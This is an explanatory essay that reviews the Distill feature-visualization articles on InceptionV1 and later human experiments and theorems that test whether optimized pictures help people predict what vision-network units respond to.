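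An activation atlas can show only combinations of activations that occur in the images used to make it, so there must be enough images, and they should resemble the ones the reader cares about. Activation Atlas generally uses a million activations and reports that 100,000 were often sufficient, but it doesn't define "sufficient", and rare patterns may need more. Suppose a pattern appears in one photograph in a thousand and covers two of its 196 positions. With one random position per photograph, a sample of a million would include the pattern about ten times, and a sample of 100,000 about once. Even ten would barely affect a cell's picture, because on a 50 × 50 grid the larger sample puts an average of 400 activations in each cell.

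In its conclusion, Activation Atlas describes a possible use for the atlas's dependence on its input images. Running an unfamiliar collection of images through the network produces an atlas that summarizes what the collection contains. Because an atlas always describes a network and a set of images together, a pattern missing from it may be missing from the images rather than from the network.

Activation Atlas shows combinations of a layer's few hundred channels that actually occur, but it doesn't show which channels make up each combination. In terms of the article's own comparison of neurons with letters, the reader sees words without their spelling. Showing combinations that occur avoids the problem that the number of possible ones is enormous. Even if each of the 512 channels in mixed4c could only be on or off, there would be about 10<sup>154</sup> combinations.

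This makes it hard to predict what a new combination would look like and hides connections between distant parts of the map. A red ball might resemble red fruit in colour and other balls in shape, but it can have only one place on a flat map. Carter and his co-authors "vaguely suspect" that matrix factorization could help, though they don't know how. They also mention the neuron addition figure from 2017 as a partial way to show how channels combine.

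The maps of different layers are not aligned, so similar features appear in unrelated places on them. The program arranges each map by which vectors are similar, and turning a finished map upside down would preserve those relationships. The top left corner of mixed4c therefore has no special connection with the top left corner of mixed4d.

Readers would benefit from knowing this much earlier, because the main text asks them to compare the shapes of regions across five layers. The same problem affects comparisons between networks. In its conclusion, Activation Atlas says that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, so atlases are inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

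UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps from the same activations, and each map can change a lot with the method's settings. The notes give no example of a region that moves, splits or disappears, so a beginner can't judge how much of the guided tour would still hold under different settings.

The size of the grid also matters, and the article compares it to the width of the bars in a histogram. If the values are 1, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 9, a single cell would give an average of 5, which is close to none of them, while two cells would give averages of about 1.3 and 8.7. A coarse grid can hide a real difference in this way. Some of the later figures reduce this problem by making the grid finer as the reader zooms in.

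Instead of using a grid, a clustering algorithm can group the original activation vectors directly. The average of each group should lie close to activations that the network really produces, which isn't guaranteed for the average of a grid cell. Activation Atlas tests three such algorithms: k-means, spherical k-means, which compares only the directions of the vectors, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions.

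Activation Atlas rejects all three alternatives to its grid mainly because their pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". This is weak evidence that the grid represents the network better. A confusing picture might accurately reflect a confusing group of activations, and choosing the method with the clearest pictures could hide that. A fairer comparison would also measure how far the vectors in each group lie from their average. The article's other reason is stronger, though it is about usability. A grid lets readers zoom in while everything stays in the same place. The article describes the choice between the grid and the alternatives as an open question.

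Another limit given in the notes is that an atlas generally takes between several minutes and several hours to make. This slows down a reader who wants to find out how stable an atlas is, since every new setting means making another one.

### What readers took from the articles

There is little evidence of how beginners understood these caveats. *On Interpretability's Robustness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports its writer's impression that some people take interpretability articles for granted even when their authors admit limits. It gives *Building Blocks* as an example and quotes its sentence about unreliable attribution techniques. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the fact that *Building Blocks* follows that sentence with reassurance.

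Another LessWrong post, *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, shows what one learner remembered. The writer made the project for an introductory AI safety course around October 2021 and describes reading about feature visualization as one of the most revealing insights into these networks in years. The post says that one node finds eyes, another finds mouths, and the combination detects faces. The writer calls this summary oversimplified, which suggests the learner picked up at least some caution. But the main lesson was that people might be able to understand neural networks, which is closer to the hopeful parts of the 2017 conclusion than to "never".

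Teaching material can also change the emphasis. *Building Blocks* has a section on whether its interfaces deserve trust, but H2O's open casebook, *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, assigns the article with a question about which interfaces would increase students' trust in how a model operates. A student could answer that question well by describing a display that is persuasive but wrong.

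### What the articles leave out

None of the three articles reports a test with people. The authors themselves judged whether a picture was meaningful, whether a group was easy to understand and whether a cluster looked worse. The patch experiments tested only the authors' own readings of their maps. *Building Blocks* comes closest to admitting this gap when it calls for research that combines machine learning with the study of how people use computers. Its standard for a trustworthy interface depends on what users conclude, which researchers can learn only by asking them.

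All three articles rely on one network, InceptionV1, but only *Building Blocks* explains that it was chosen because its neurons seem unusually meaningful. *Feature Visualization* doesn't mention that its network may be a favourable case, and its subtitle, "How neural networks build up their understanding of images", refers to neural networks in general. *Activation Atlas* introduces InceptionV1 as the winner of a 2014 competition, and its remark about testing on only one model concerns the patches. Someone who reads only *Feature Visualization* or *Activation Atlas* could assume that any good image network would give similar pictures.

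The figures rarely show failures. *Feature Visualization* shows the noise that plain optimization produces, but presents it as a problem that the following sections largely solve. The displays in *Building Blocks* lead to sensible explanations involving floppy ears and cats, and the article gives no example of an explanation that turned out to be false. *Activation Atlas* mentions comparisons that revealed no useful patches but doesn't show any of them.

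A beginner who later gets a meaningless picture therefore has little to compare it with and may suspect a mistake in the code. The appendix to the 2017 article helps most here, because it includes the channels that nobody would pick for a figure. A reader could open mixed5b, try to name what each of the first twenty channels responds to, and count the failures.

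## Do these pictures help people predict what a network responds to?

In 2020 a group at the University of Tübingen showed people pictures of what a channel responds to, then asked them to predict its response to new photographs. None of the three Distill articles includes an experiment of this kind. Most later studies with human participants have adapted the Tübingen method.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives a simple formula for how useful an explanation is:

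$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

If people predict correctly 67% of the time with the pictures and 60% without them, the pictures raise accuracy by 7 percentage points. Comparing the two matters because people can often guess correctly without the pictures' help.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, put two photographs in the middle of a screen. One strongly activated a chosen channel of InceptionV1, and the other gave it one of its lowest activations. On one side were nine reference pictures that strongly activated the channel, and on the other were nine with the opposite effect. Participants had to pick the photograph that also strongly activated the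 channel. The reference pictures were either photographs or images optimized with the 2017 method, including its diversity term. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. They saw 45 channels from all nine Inception modules. The researchers had drawn 36 of these at random and picked the other nine for being easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized pictures and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference pictures, they were close to chance.

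The optimized pictures helped a lot, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. With photographs, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly, and they reported high confidence much more often.

The second experiment had 23 participants, of whom 13 were lay people, and covered 80 randomly chosen channels. It also varied the number of reference pictures:

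| Experiment | Reference pictures | Correct with optimized pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One high | 64% | 73% |

Photographs were better in every arrangement, but how much better is uncertain. With 18 reference pictures, the difference was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other. The last row is the most relevant to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Activation Atlas*, which usually show a single optimized picture for each channel or cell.

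Experts and lay people did about equally well. Hand-picked channels were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring about the Distill figures, which often show hand-picked examples. But the experiments had few participants and only nine hand-picked channels, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitive the optimized pictures seemed as explanations of photographs that activated the same channel. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral. After the second experiment, the ratings had risen significantly for only one of the three channels rated. A few participants found the optimized pictures exhausting to understand.

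The researchers also looked at individual channels and were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. People can apparently match a photograph to a set of pictures without being able to name what the pictures have in common, so a high score on this task is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem.

### Did the task favour photographs?

The group's plain-language summary, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2020), explains that the task is essentially to choose the photograph that looks more like the high-activation pictures. A photograph usually looks more like another photograph than like an optimized image. The strongly activating photograph and the reference photographs also came from the same set of about 110, out of 50,000, that activated the channel most.

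The top photographs for the curve detectors in mixed3b, for example, often show clocks. A participant could decide that such a channel detects clocks, choose another clock, and be right without realizing that the channel detects curves.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs had an unfair advantage. They replied that explanations of a network are mainly meant to show how it behaves on natural images. Supporters of feature visualization had also claimed that optimized pictures capture more precisely what a channel is sensitive to, so the pictures should have helped too. This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict how a network will respond to ordinary photographs, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know why a channel responds, because the task doesn't distinguish a clock detector from a curve detector.

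The optimized reference pictures also activated the channels roughly ten times as much as the reference photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the activation level of a photograph, the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so stopping early isn't enough to make the comparison fair.

### Covering part of a photograph

The Tübingen group's next experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the 2017 argument that optimized pictures isolate the causes of a response. Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. In each copy, they covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels, about a sixth of the network's input. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where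 it left the activation as high as possible in the other.

Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If a square covers a dog's eyes in one copy and its mouth in the other, someone who knows that the channel detects eyes, and not whole faces, will choose the copy with the eyes visible. Because both copies come from the same photograph, a general resemblance to the reference pictures helps much less than in the earlier task.

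There were five groups of 50 online participants:

- One group saw no reference pictures and chose correctly 60% of the time.
- Another saw nine optimized pictures and scored 67%.
- The other three saw nine photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four optimized pictures, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. These groups scored between 66% and 67%.

Only the group without pictures differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

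Much of the accuracy came from common sense. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores about 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as a patch of blue sky. Any of the reference pictures improved on these simple rules by only about 4 points.

This is fairly strong evidence that people who look at the pictures don't get the supposed advantage of optimization, at least for an average channel. It doesn't settle cases like the figure captioned "Baseball—or stripes?", where the doubt is between an object and its own texture. Covering parts of a photograph can separate an eye from a snout, but it usually can't separate an object from its surface. A square that covers the baseball also covers the stripes, so the result would be the same under either explanation.

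The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the reference pictures. Accuracy varied a lot between the 18 channels and was close to chance for many. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, but in some photographs the effects were similar.

The Distill articles recommend looking at optimized pictures and photographs together. In this experiment, the combination was no better than photographs alone. However, the mixed group saw four optimized pictures in place of four of the nine photographs, and adding them to the full nine would have been closer to what the articles advise.

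### Are newer networks easier to read?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel returned to the task with two different photographs and compared InceptionV1 with eight other networks. The largest had 89 million weights, compared with fewer than seven million in InceptionV1, and some were trained on 400 million images. The researchers tested about 84 units from each network and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 answers passed their quality checks.

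None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. They also scored higher with photographs than with optimized pictures in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because they didn't trust the pictures that the available methods produced.

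Poor settings probably don't explain this result. The researchers adjusted the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit and kept only pictures that activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

The optimized pictures from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people significantly more than those from any other network tested except InceptionV1. This fits the suspicion that InceptionV1 is a favourable case. A beginner who learns to read the pictures in the Distill articles and then makes some for an ordinary ResNet-50 will probably find them harder to use.

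The researchers also made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the photographs with the most extreme activations with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized pictures as references, and it fell sharply with photographs too. Both kinds of pictures show what activates a channel most, but they are a poor guide to the rest of its range. The 82% from the first experiment therefore applies only to the very top and bottom of that range, as Borowski and colleagues had warned it might.

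Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with optimized pictures. When people had seen photographs, they were more often correct when confident than when hesitant for almost all the networks. With optimized pictures, this was true for at most two networks, so someone who feels sure of what such a picture shows still has reason to test the idea.

### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They kept the low-activation reference photographs but replaced the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

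Participants could pick the right photograph by elimination, without any idea of what the unit detects. If the low-activation pictures include corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, the other is probably the right answer.

This matters most when comparing networks. Zimmermann and his co-authors reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted what people could achieve by elimination, which left 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 and reversed their order. Nobody has measured this correction for all nine networks, so the finding that newer networks are no easier to read than InceptionV1 is now less secure.

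Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs over optimized pictures. In part of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single high-activation picture and no low-activation ones, so participants couldn't answer by elimination. They were still right more often with photographs (73%) than with optimized pictures (64%).

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks. In one, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers studied six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 people. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and each came with a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature responded in them.

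On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a newer and more general network that learned without labels, to 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels. Yet people were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of those features agreed with each other the least.

These scores show that optimized pictures, photographs and heatmaps together can be quite informative, which supports the articles' advice to use more than one kind of evidence. Because every participant saw all three, we can't tell from the scores how much the optimized pictures contributed.

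### Do clearer pictures help more?

MACO and VITAL, the newer visualization methods described earlier, produce clearer pictures for modern networks. Both papers tested their methods with people, using versions of the task with covered squares.

In the study by Fel and colleagues described earlier, MACO pictures helped people more than pictures made with the 2017 method. The units stood for classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli". Compared with seeing no pictures, MACO pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, MACO pictures with unimportant areas made transparent by about 2.0, and pictures made with the 2017 method by about 1.3. These factors are calculated from the log-odds reported in the study.

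To see what these factors mean, suppose people are right 60% of the time without pictures, which is odds of 1.5 to 1:

| Pictures | Odds of being right | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2017 method | 1.9 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency | 3.0 | 75% |
| MACO | 3.8 | 79% |

The 2017 pictures may have been useful even though they showed no significant benefit. An improvement from 60% to 66% would be close to the one Zimmermann and colleagues measured on InceptionV1 in 2021. Their experiment tested different units in a different network, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

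The MACO team also learned that the placement of the squares matters a lot. In a pilot with 42 people, one of the squares often covered only background, and even the participants who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time. For the main study, the team moved that square onto another object or another part of the same one, so that common sense would help participants less.

The authors of VITAL ran a similar test with another 42 people. Görgün and colleagues used four randomly selected class units and nine inner units of ResNet50:

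| Pictures | Correct for class units | Correct for inner units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | n/a |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

VITAL came first or joint first, but its advantage is based on few answers. The percentages for inner units would be consistent with 120 correct answers out of 126 for VITAL and 110 out of 126 for the 2017 method. A larger problem is that the study reports no group without pictures, so nobody can calculate the utility of any of the four methods. If common sense alone could produce a score like the 83% in the MACO pilot, most of these percentages would be weak evidence that the pictures help.

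Neither team compared its pictures with photographs, although the Tübingen experiments had shown that photographs are the baseline that generated pictures need to outperform. The comparison would be especially informative for VITAL, because it would show whether users learn anything from the generated pictures that they couldn't learn from VITAL's reference photographs.

### Testing the articles as teaching

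All these experiments tested the pictures, not how well the Distill articles teach. Participants received instructions and a few practice questions. Borowski and colleagues, for example, told lay people that some images were a computer program's "favorite images." Participants did not read about unit 143 and the dog's head, adjust the optimization with sliders, or learn why one picture might show only part of what a channel detects.

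Most of the experts in the Tübingen laboratory had already worked with feature visualization, so they are the closest group here to readers of the articles. They did no better than lay people. But the researchers don't report which experts had read the articles, and matching pictures isn't the main skill the articles teach. A good reader of *Feature Visualization* should also know when a picture might be misleading, and none of these tasks measures that.

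A direct test would randomly assign beginners to read either the 2017 article or a textbook chapter of similar length. Both groups would then see optimized pictures of unfamiliar channels, say what they think each channel detects and how sure they are, and predict its response to new images. Some of those images should distinguish between rival explanations, as drawn curves and clocks do. If the article teaches well, its readers should predict more accurately than the textbook readers and be less confident about channels with confusing pictures, such as many in mixed5b.

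The displays in the two later articles would need their own tests, because the experiments here covered single units or features. A semantic dictionary also shows the activations for one photograph, and an activation atlas shows averages of many activation vectors. A person might be good at recognizing a floppy ear and still misjudge whether it raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

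## Do the pictures reflect how a network handles real images?

An optimized picture can raise the "Labrador retriever" logit higher than any photograph of a Labrador does, but through different channels than a photograph would. Suppose the logit is twice the response of a floppy-ear channel plus half the response of a texture channel. A photograph with an ear response of 5 and no texture response gives a logit of 10. An optimized picture with no ear response and a texture response of 40 gives a logit of 20. The picture correctly shows that the texture can raise the logit, but the photograph's logit came entirely from the ear channel.

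*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests an unaltered InceptionV1 for this kind of mismatch and proves theorems about what feature visualizations can guarantee. It also shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. Few people have a reason to do that, so the first two results matter more to an ordinary reader.

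### A check on the path through the network

The test uses the network's class units because everyone knows what they should respond to. If a picture optimized for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. In each layer, Geirhos and colleagues measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

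- two photographs of the same class;
- two photographs of different classes;
- a photograph and a feature visualization of the same class.

They then put the last result on a scale set by the other two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{visualization}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

If the three similarities in some layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, in the order listed, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

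They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. For example, the activations (9, 4, 1, 0) and (90, 12, 3, 0) have a correlation of 1 because their order is the same. Ignoring size suits the comparison because optimized pictures often produce much larger activations than photographs. Two other measures led to the same conclusion.

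Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all 1,000 classes in full would take about 1,800 years of computing, so they picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They used Lucent's implementation of the 2017 method, with 512 steps instead of 2,560, and left out photographs the network misclassified.

The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, where a "cat" visualization was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of airplanes or pizza were. It rose in the last third. Some rise there is almost inevitable, because the optimizer pushes up the class logit, which is computed from the layers just before it. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the earlier processing was the same.

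They accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in its edges and textures, but they worry about the lack of similarity in the middle layers, where the 2017 article describes detectors for parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed because they were unlike the photographs the network was trained on. The researchers recalculated the two reference levels with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, which shows things outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although the visualizations may be far less like the training photographs than either collection is.

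### How much does a score of zero prove?

The scale can make a small difference look large. In an early layer, two photographs of cats may be hardly more alike than one of a cat and one of an airplane, because edges and colours are poor clues to the class. The score stretches the gap, however small, to run from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers with a gap below 0.01, but where the gap is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the raw correlation still moves the score by 0.5. The scores from the middle of the network are probably better evidence, because photographs of one class should have more in common there.

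The comparison also seems to match activations position by position, since it covered all 802,816 numbers in the block for the largest layer. If so, a visualization with six cats' heads scattered across it would match a photograph of one central head poorly, even if both activated the same channels. Photographs of one class differ in layout too, but photographers tend to put the subject near the middle. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show whether the same detectors respond, regardless of where in the image.

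The result applies directly only to pictures of classes. Most pictures in the Distill articles show hidden channels or combinations of them. A channel in mixed4a depends only on the layers before it, and a similar check for that channel would need photographs that activate it, since photographs aren't labeled by channel. If the optimizer can raise a class logit without the usual activity in the middle layers, it may be able to activate a channel in mixed5a in the same way. The check is therefore worth running on hidden channels, though we can't infer their scores from the result for classes.

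*Don't trust your eyes* nevertheless concludes, in bold type, that feature visualization doesn't explain how neural networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than its evidence, which comes from ten classes in one network, and the paper acknowledges that other networks might give different results. It also suggests that the different paths could explain why people in the Tübingen experiments predicted better with photographs than with optimized pictures. This is plausible, but those experiments used hidden channels rather than classes.

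A picture could also pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well, even though the cow doesn't affect the unit's response.

### Pictures that start from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with a new kind of picture. Its method begins with a photograph instead of noise and maximizes

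$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\|$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $x$ is the changing image, $f$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\tau$ is a random transformation applied to both images. The function $h$ gives the activations in another layer, usually an early one, and the penalty keeps them close to those the photograph produces. With $\lambda = 0$, the result drifts towards an ordinary feature visualization, and with a very large $\lambda$ the photograph hardly changes.

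Ordinary visualizations did poorly again. The new images made with a moderate penalty resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled each other, so the paper calls them "supernatural".

An image's activations can correlate more strongly with those of photographs in a class than the photographs' activations do with each other. Suppose half the variance in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern shared by the whole class and half from details of that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. An image with only the shared pattern has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them, because it has no details of its own to lower the correlation.

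The high score is partly built into the method, since the penalty rewards activations like those of a photograph. Another problem appears in the paper's own example, in which a photograph of an iguana was altered to amplify the classes it inhibited most, including "school bus". The image changed a great deal, and a viewer might think the network had seen something like a bus in the original. The paper therefore recommends using attribution to hide changes in areas that didn't contribute to the unit's response.

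*Feature Accentuation* acknowledges that keeping the image close to a photograph can hide an accidental clue the network relies on, a drawback similar to MACO's. In a small experiment, people predicted a unit's response correctly 58.4% of the time with its images and 55.9% with top photographs, but the standard errors were about 5 percentage points.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

Görgün and colleagues used t-SNE to map the activations in a network's next-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Pictures made with the 2017 method for all five breeds collapsed to one point away from the photographs. This suggests that the mismatch can continue into very late layers, although the size of a gap on a t-SNE map isn't reliable.

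The pictures from VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' own method, landed in the middle of the correct clusters, as expected for a method that copies the activations of photographs. DeepInversion's pictures also landed in the correct clusters, but the researchers found it hard to recognize a dog in them. A picture can therefore resemble photographs inside the network without being much use to a person.

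Other researchers have tested the method on a model of the brain's responses, where they already knew what each region responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* made five pictures for each of seven regions. The patterns became larger and more organized across four successive visual areas, from V1 to V4, as neuroscientists would expect. All five pictures for the face area had facial features, and all five for an area that responds to motion had streaks like those in a photograph of something moving, although the method could produce only still images.

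The results for other regions were less clear. The pictures for an area that responds to scenes and buildings showed parallel lines, which the paper does not claim are architecture. The picture for V3 activated V4 more strongly than V3 itself. The researchers also judged the pictures by eye, knowing what each should show. Still, the face pictures are good evidence that an image can have the right subject even when it activates a region much more strongly than a photograph does.

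*Probing the Probes* offers weaker support of the same kind. Its optimized images for six concepts, including "boat" and "pool table", showed exaggerated features of each concept and were consistent with the photographs that best matched the concept's direction in activation space. This comparison also relied on looking at the images.

Papers about these methods define a faithful picture in different ways. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* calls images faithful if they strongly activate the chosen feature, and treats closeness to natural images as a separate goal. By that definition, the texture picture with a logit of 20 at the start of this section is more faithful than the photograph with a logit of 10. Geirhos and colleagues also want the network to produce the activation in the same way it does for photographs.

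### Two neurons with the same pictures

The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* concern an ideal version of the method, in which the optimizer always finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and also gives the user both values. They are about how well the user could then predict the activation for any other image.

A small example, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be the share of an image that stripes cover, from 0 to 1, and compare two neurons:

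$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x)$$

| Share covered by stripes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons reach their lowest activation, 0, on an image without stripes and their highest, 1, on an image covered in them. The user could therefore get the same two pictures for both neurons, yet their activations differ for every image in between. When stripes cover half the image, neuron 1 doesn't respond at all and neuron 2 responds as strongly as it can. (Each neuron has a flat stretch, so one of its two extreme images isn't unique. Tilting that stretch very slightly would fix this without changing the argument.)

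At the halfway point, a user who can't tell the neurons apart does best to guess 0.5, and will be wrong by 0.5 either way. Someone who ignored the pictures and always guessed the midpoint between the two activations would do just as well. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds very generally. For any neuron and any rule for reading its pictures, there is a neuron with the same pictures and the same two activations for which

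$$\max_x |f(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

where $f(x)$ is the true activation and $D(x)$ is the prediction.

They also tried an easier goal, which was to predict only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table gives the main results. "No" means that no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a correct prediction:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict the activation, even roughly? | Can the user tell which extreme it is closer to? |
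|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curved like a bowl) | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The weighted sum is a surprising entry because it is so simple. For example, given two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, one neuron could compute $x_1$ and another $1 - x_2$. Both have their lowest activation for the image (0, 1) and their highest for (1, 0), but for (1, 1) the first neuron's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.

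This failure depends on the brightness limits. If the method fixes the overall magnitude of the image, as in the 2009 formula, the best image for a weighted sum is proportional to its weights. That image and the two activations together determine the function completely. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization might help similarly, but only for functions of this simple kind.

They also tested a prediction suggested by the theory, that people should find simpler units easier to interpret. They took 84 units of InceptionV1 that people had already tried to interpret, started from photographs that strongly activated each one, and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one optimization step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier to interpret (correlation −0.36). But how far the whole path departed from a straight line had almost no relation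 to how easy people found the units to interpret, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Do the theorems apply to real neurons?

Proving that a misleading neuron could exist doesn't show that typical neurons mislead. The theorems cover even networks trained in the standard way, but for that case the proof uses training data chosen to produce the required function, so it doesn't show that training on ImageNet would produce two neurons like those in the stripes example.

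Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces them.

People also did better than chance in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues. This is consistent with the theory because a reader's guesses may happen to suit a particular neuron, though Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody currently knows in advance which neurons those are. The task also compared photographs from opposite ends of the activation range, where the two stripe neurons agree. When a later experiment used less extreme photographs, accuracy with optimized pictures fell almost to chance, as expected if the pictures reveal little about the middle of the range.

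The best practical reply is that, for some channels, the 2017 article shows photographs from across the range of activations as well as optimized pictures. Three photographs with stripes covering 25%, 50% and 75% of the image would distinguish neuron 1 from neuron 2.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorems also extend to photographs, because two functions can share their top five or ten images and still behave differently on nearby ones. This is a strong argument against looking only at the top photographs, but a weaker one against sampling photographs from the whole range of activations, although no finite sample can guarantee how the network handles every other image. The two later Distill articles give readers less chance to check the pictures against photographs, since semantic dictionaries and atlases usually show an optimized picture alone.

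### Exploring and confirming

*Don't trust your eyes* recommends feature visualization for exploratory but not confirmatory use. A researcher can use a picture to form a hypothesis, such as that unit 143 responds to fur and not to dogs' heads. Confirming the hypothesis requires evidence that it is true of real images, and the picture can't provide much of that evidence because the researcher chose the hypothesis to fit it.

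A confirmatory test needs new images and a prediction that could fail. For unit 143, comparing furry rugs with short-haired dogs' heads would qualify if the researcher wrote down the prediction and chose the photographs before looking at any activations. The curves that Cammarata and his co-authors drew and the locomotive pasted beside a snorkeller were used for tests of this kind. In both cases, researchers got an idea from a picture and tested it by checking how the network responded to a different image.

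Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining the pictures with other methods, including photographs from the dataset, and running their check on any new visualization method. But they advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualization, because a network that someone else trained may have been altered to produce misleading pictures.
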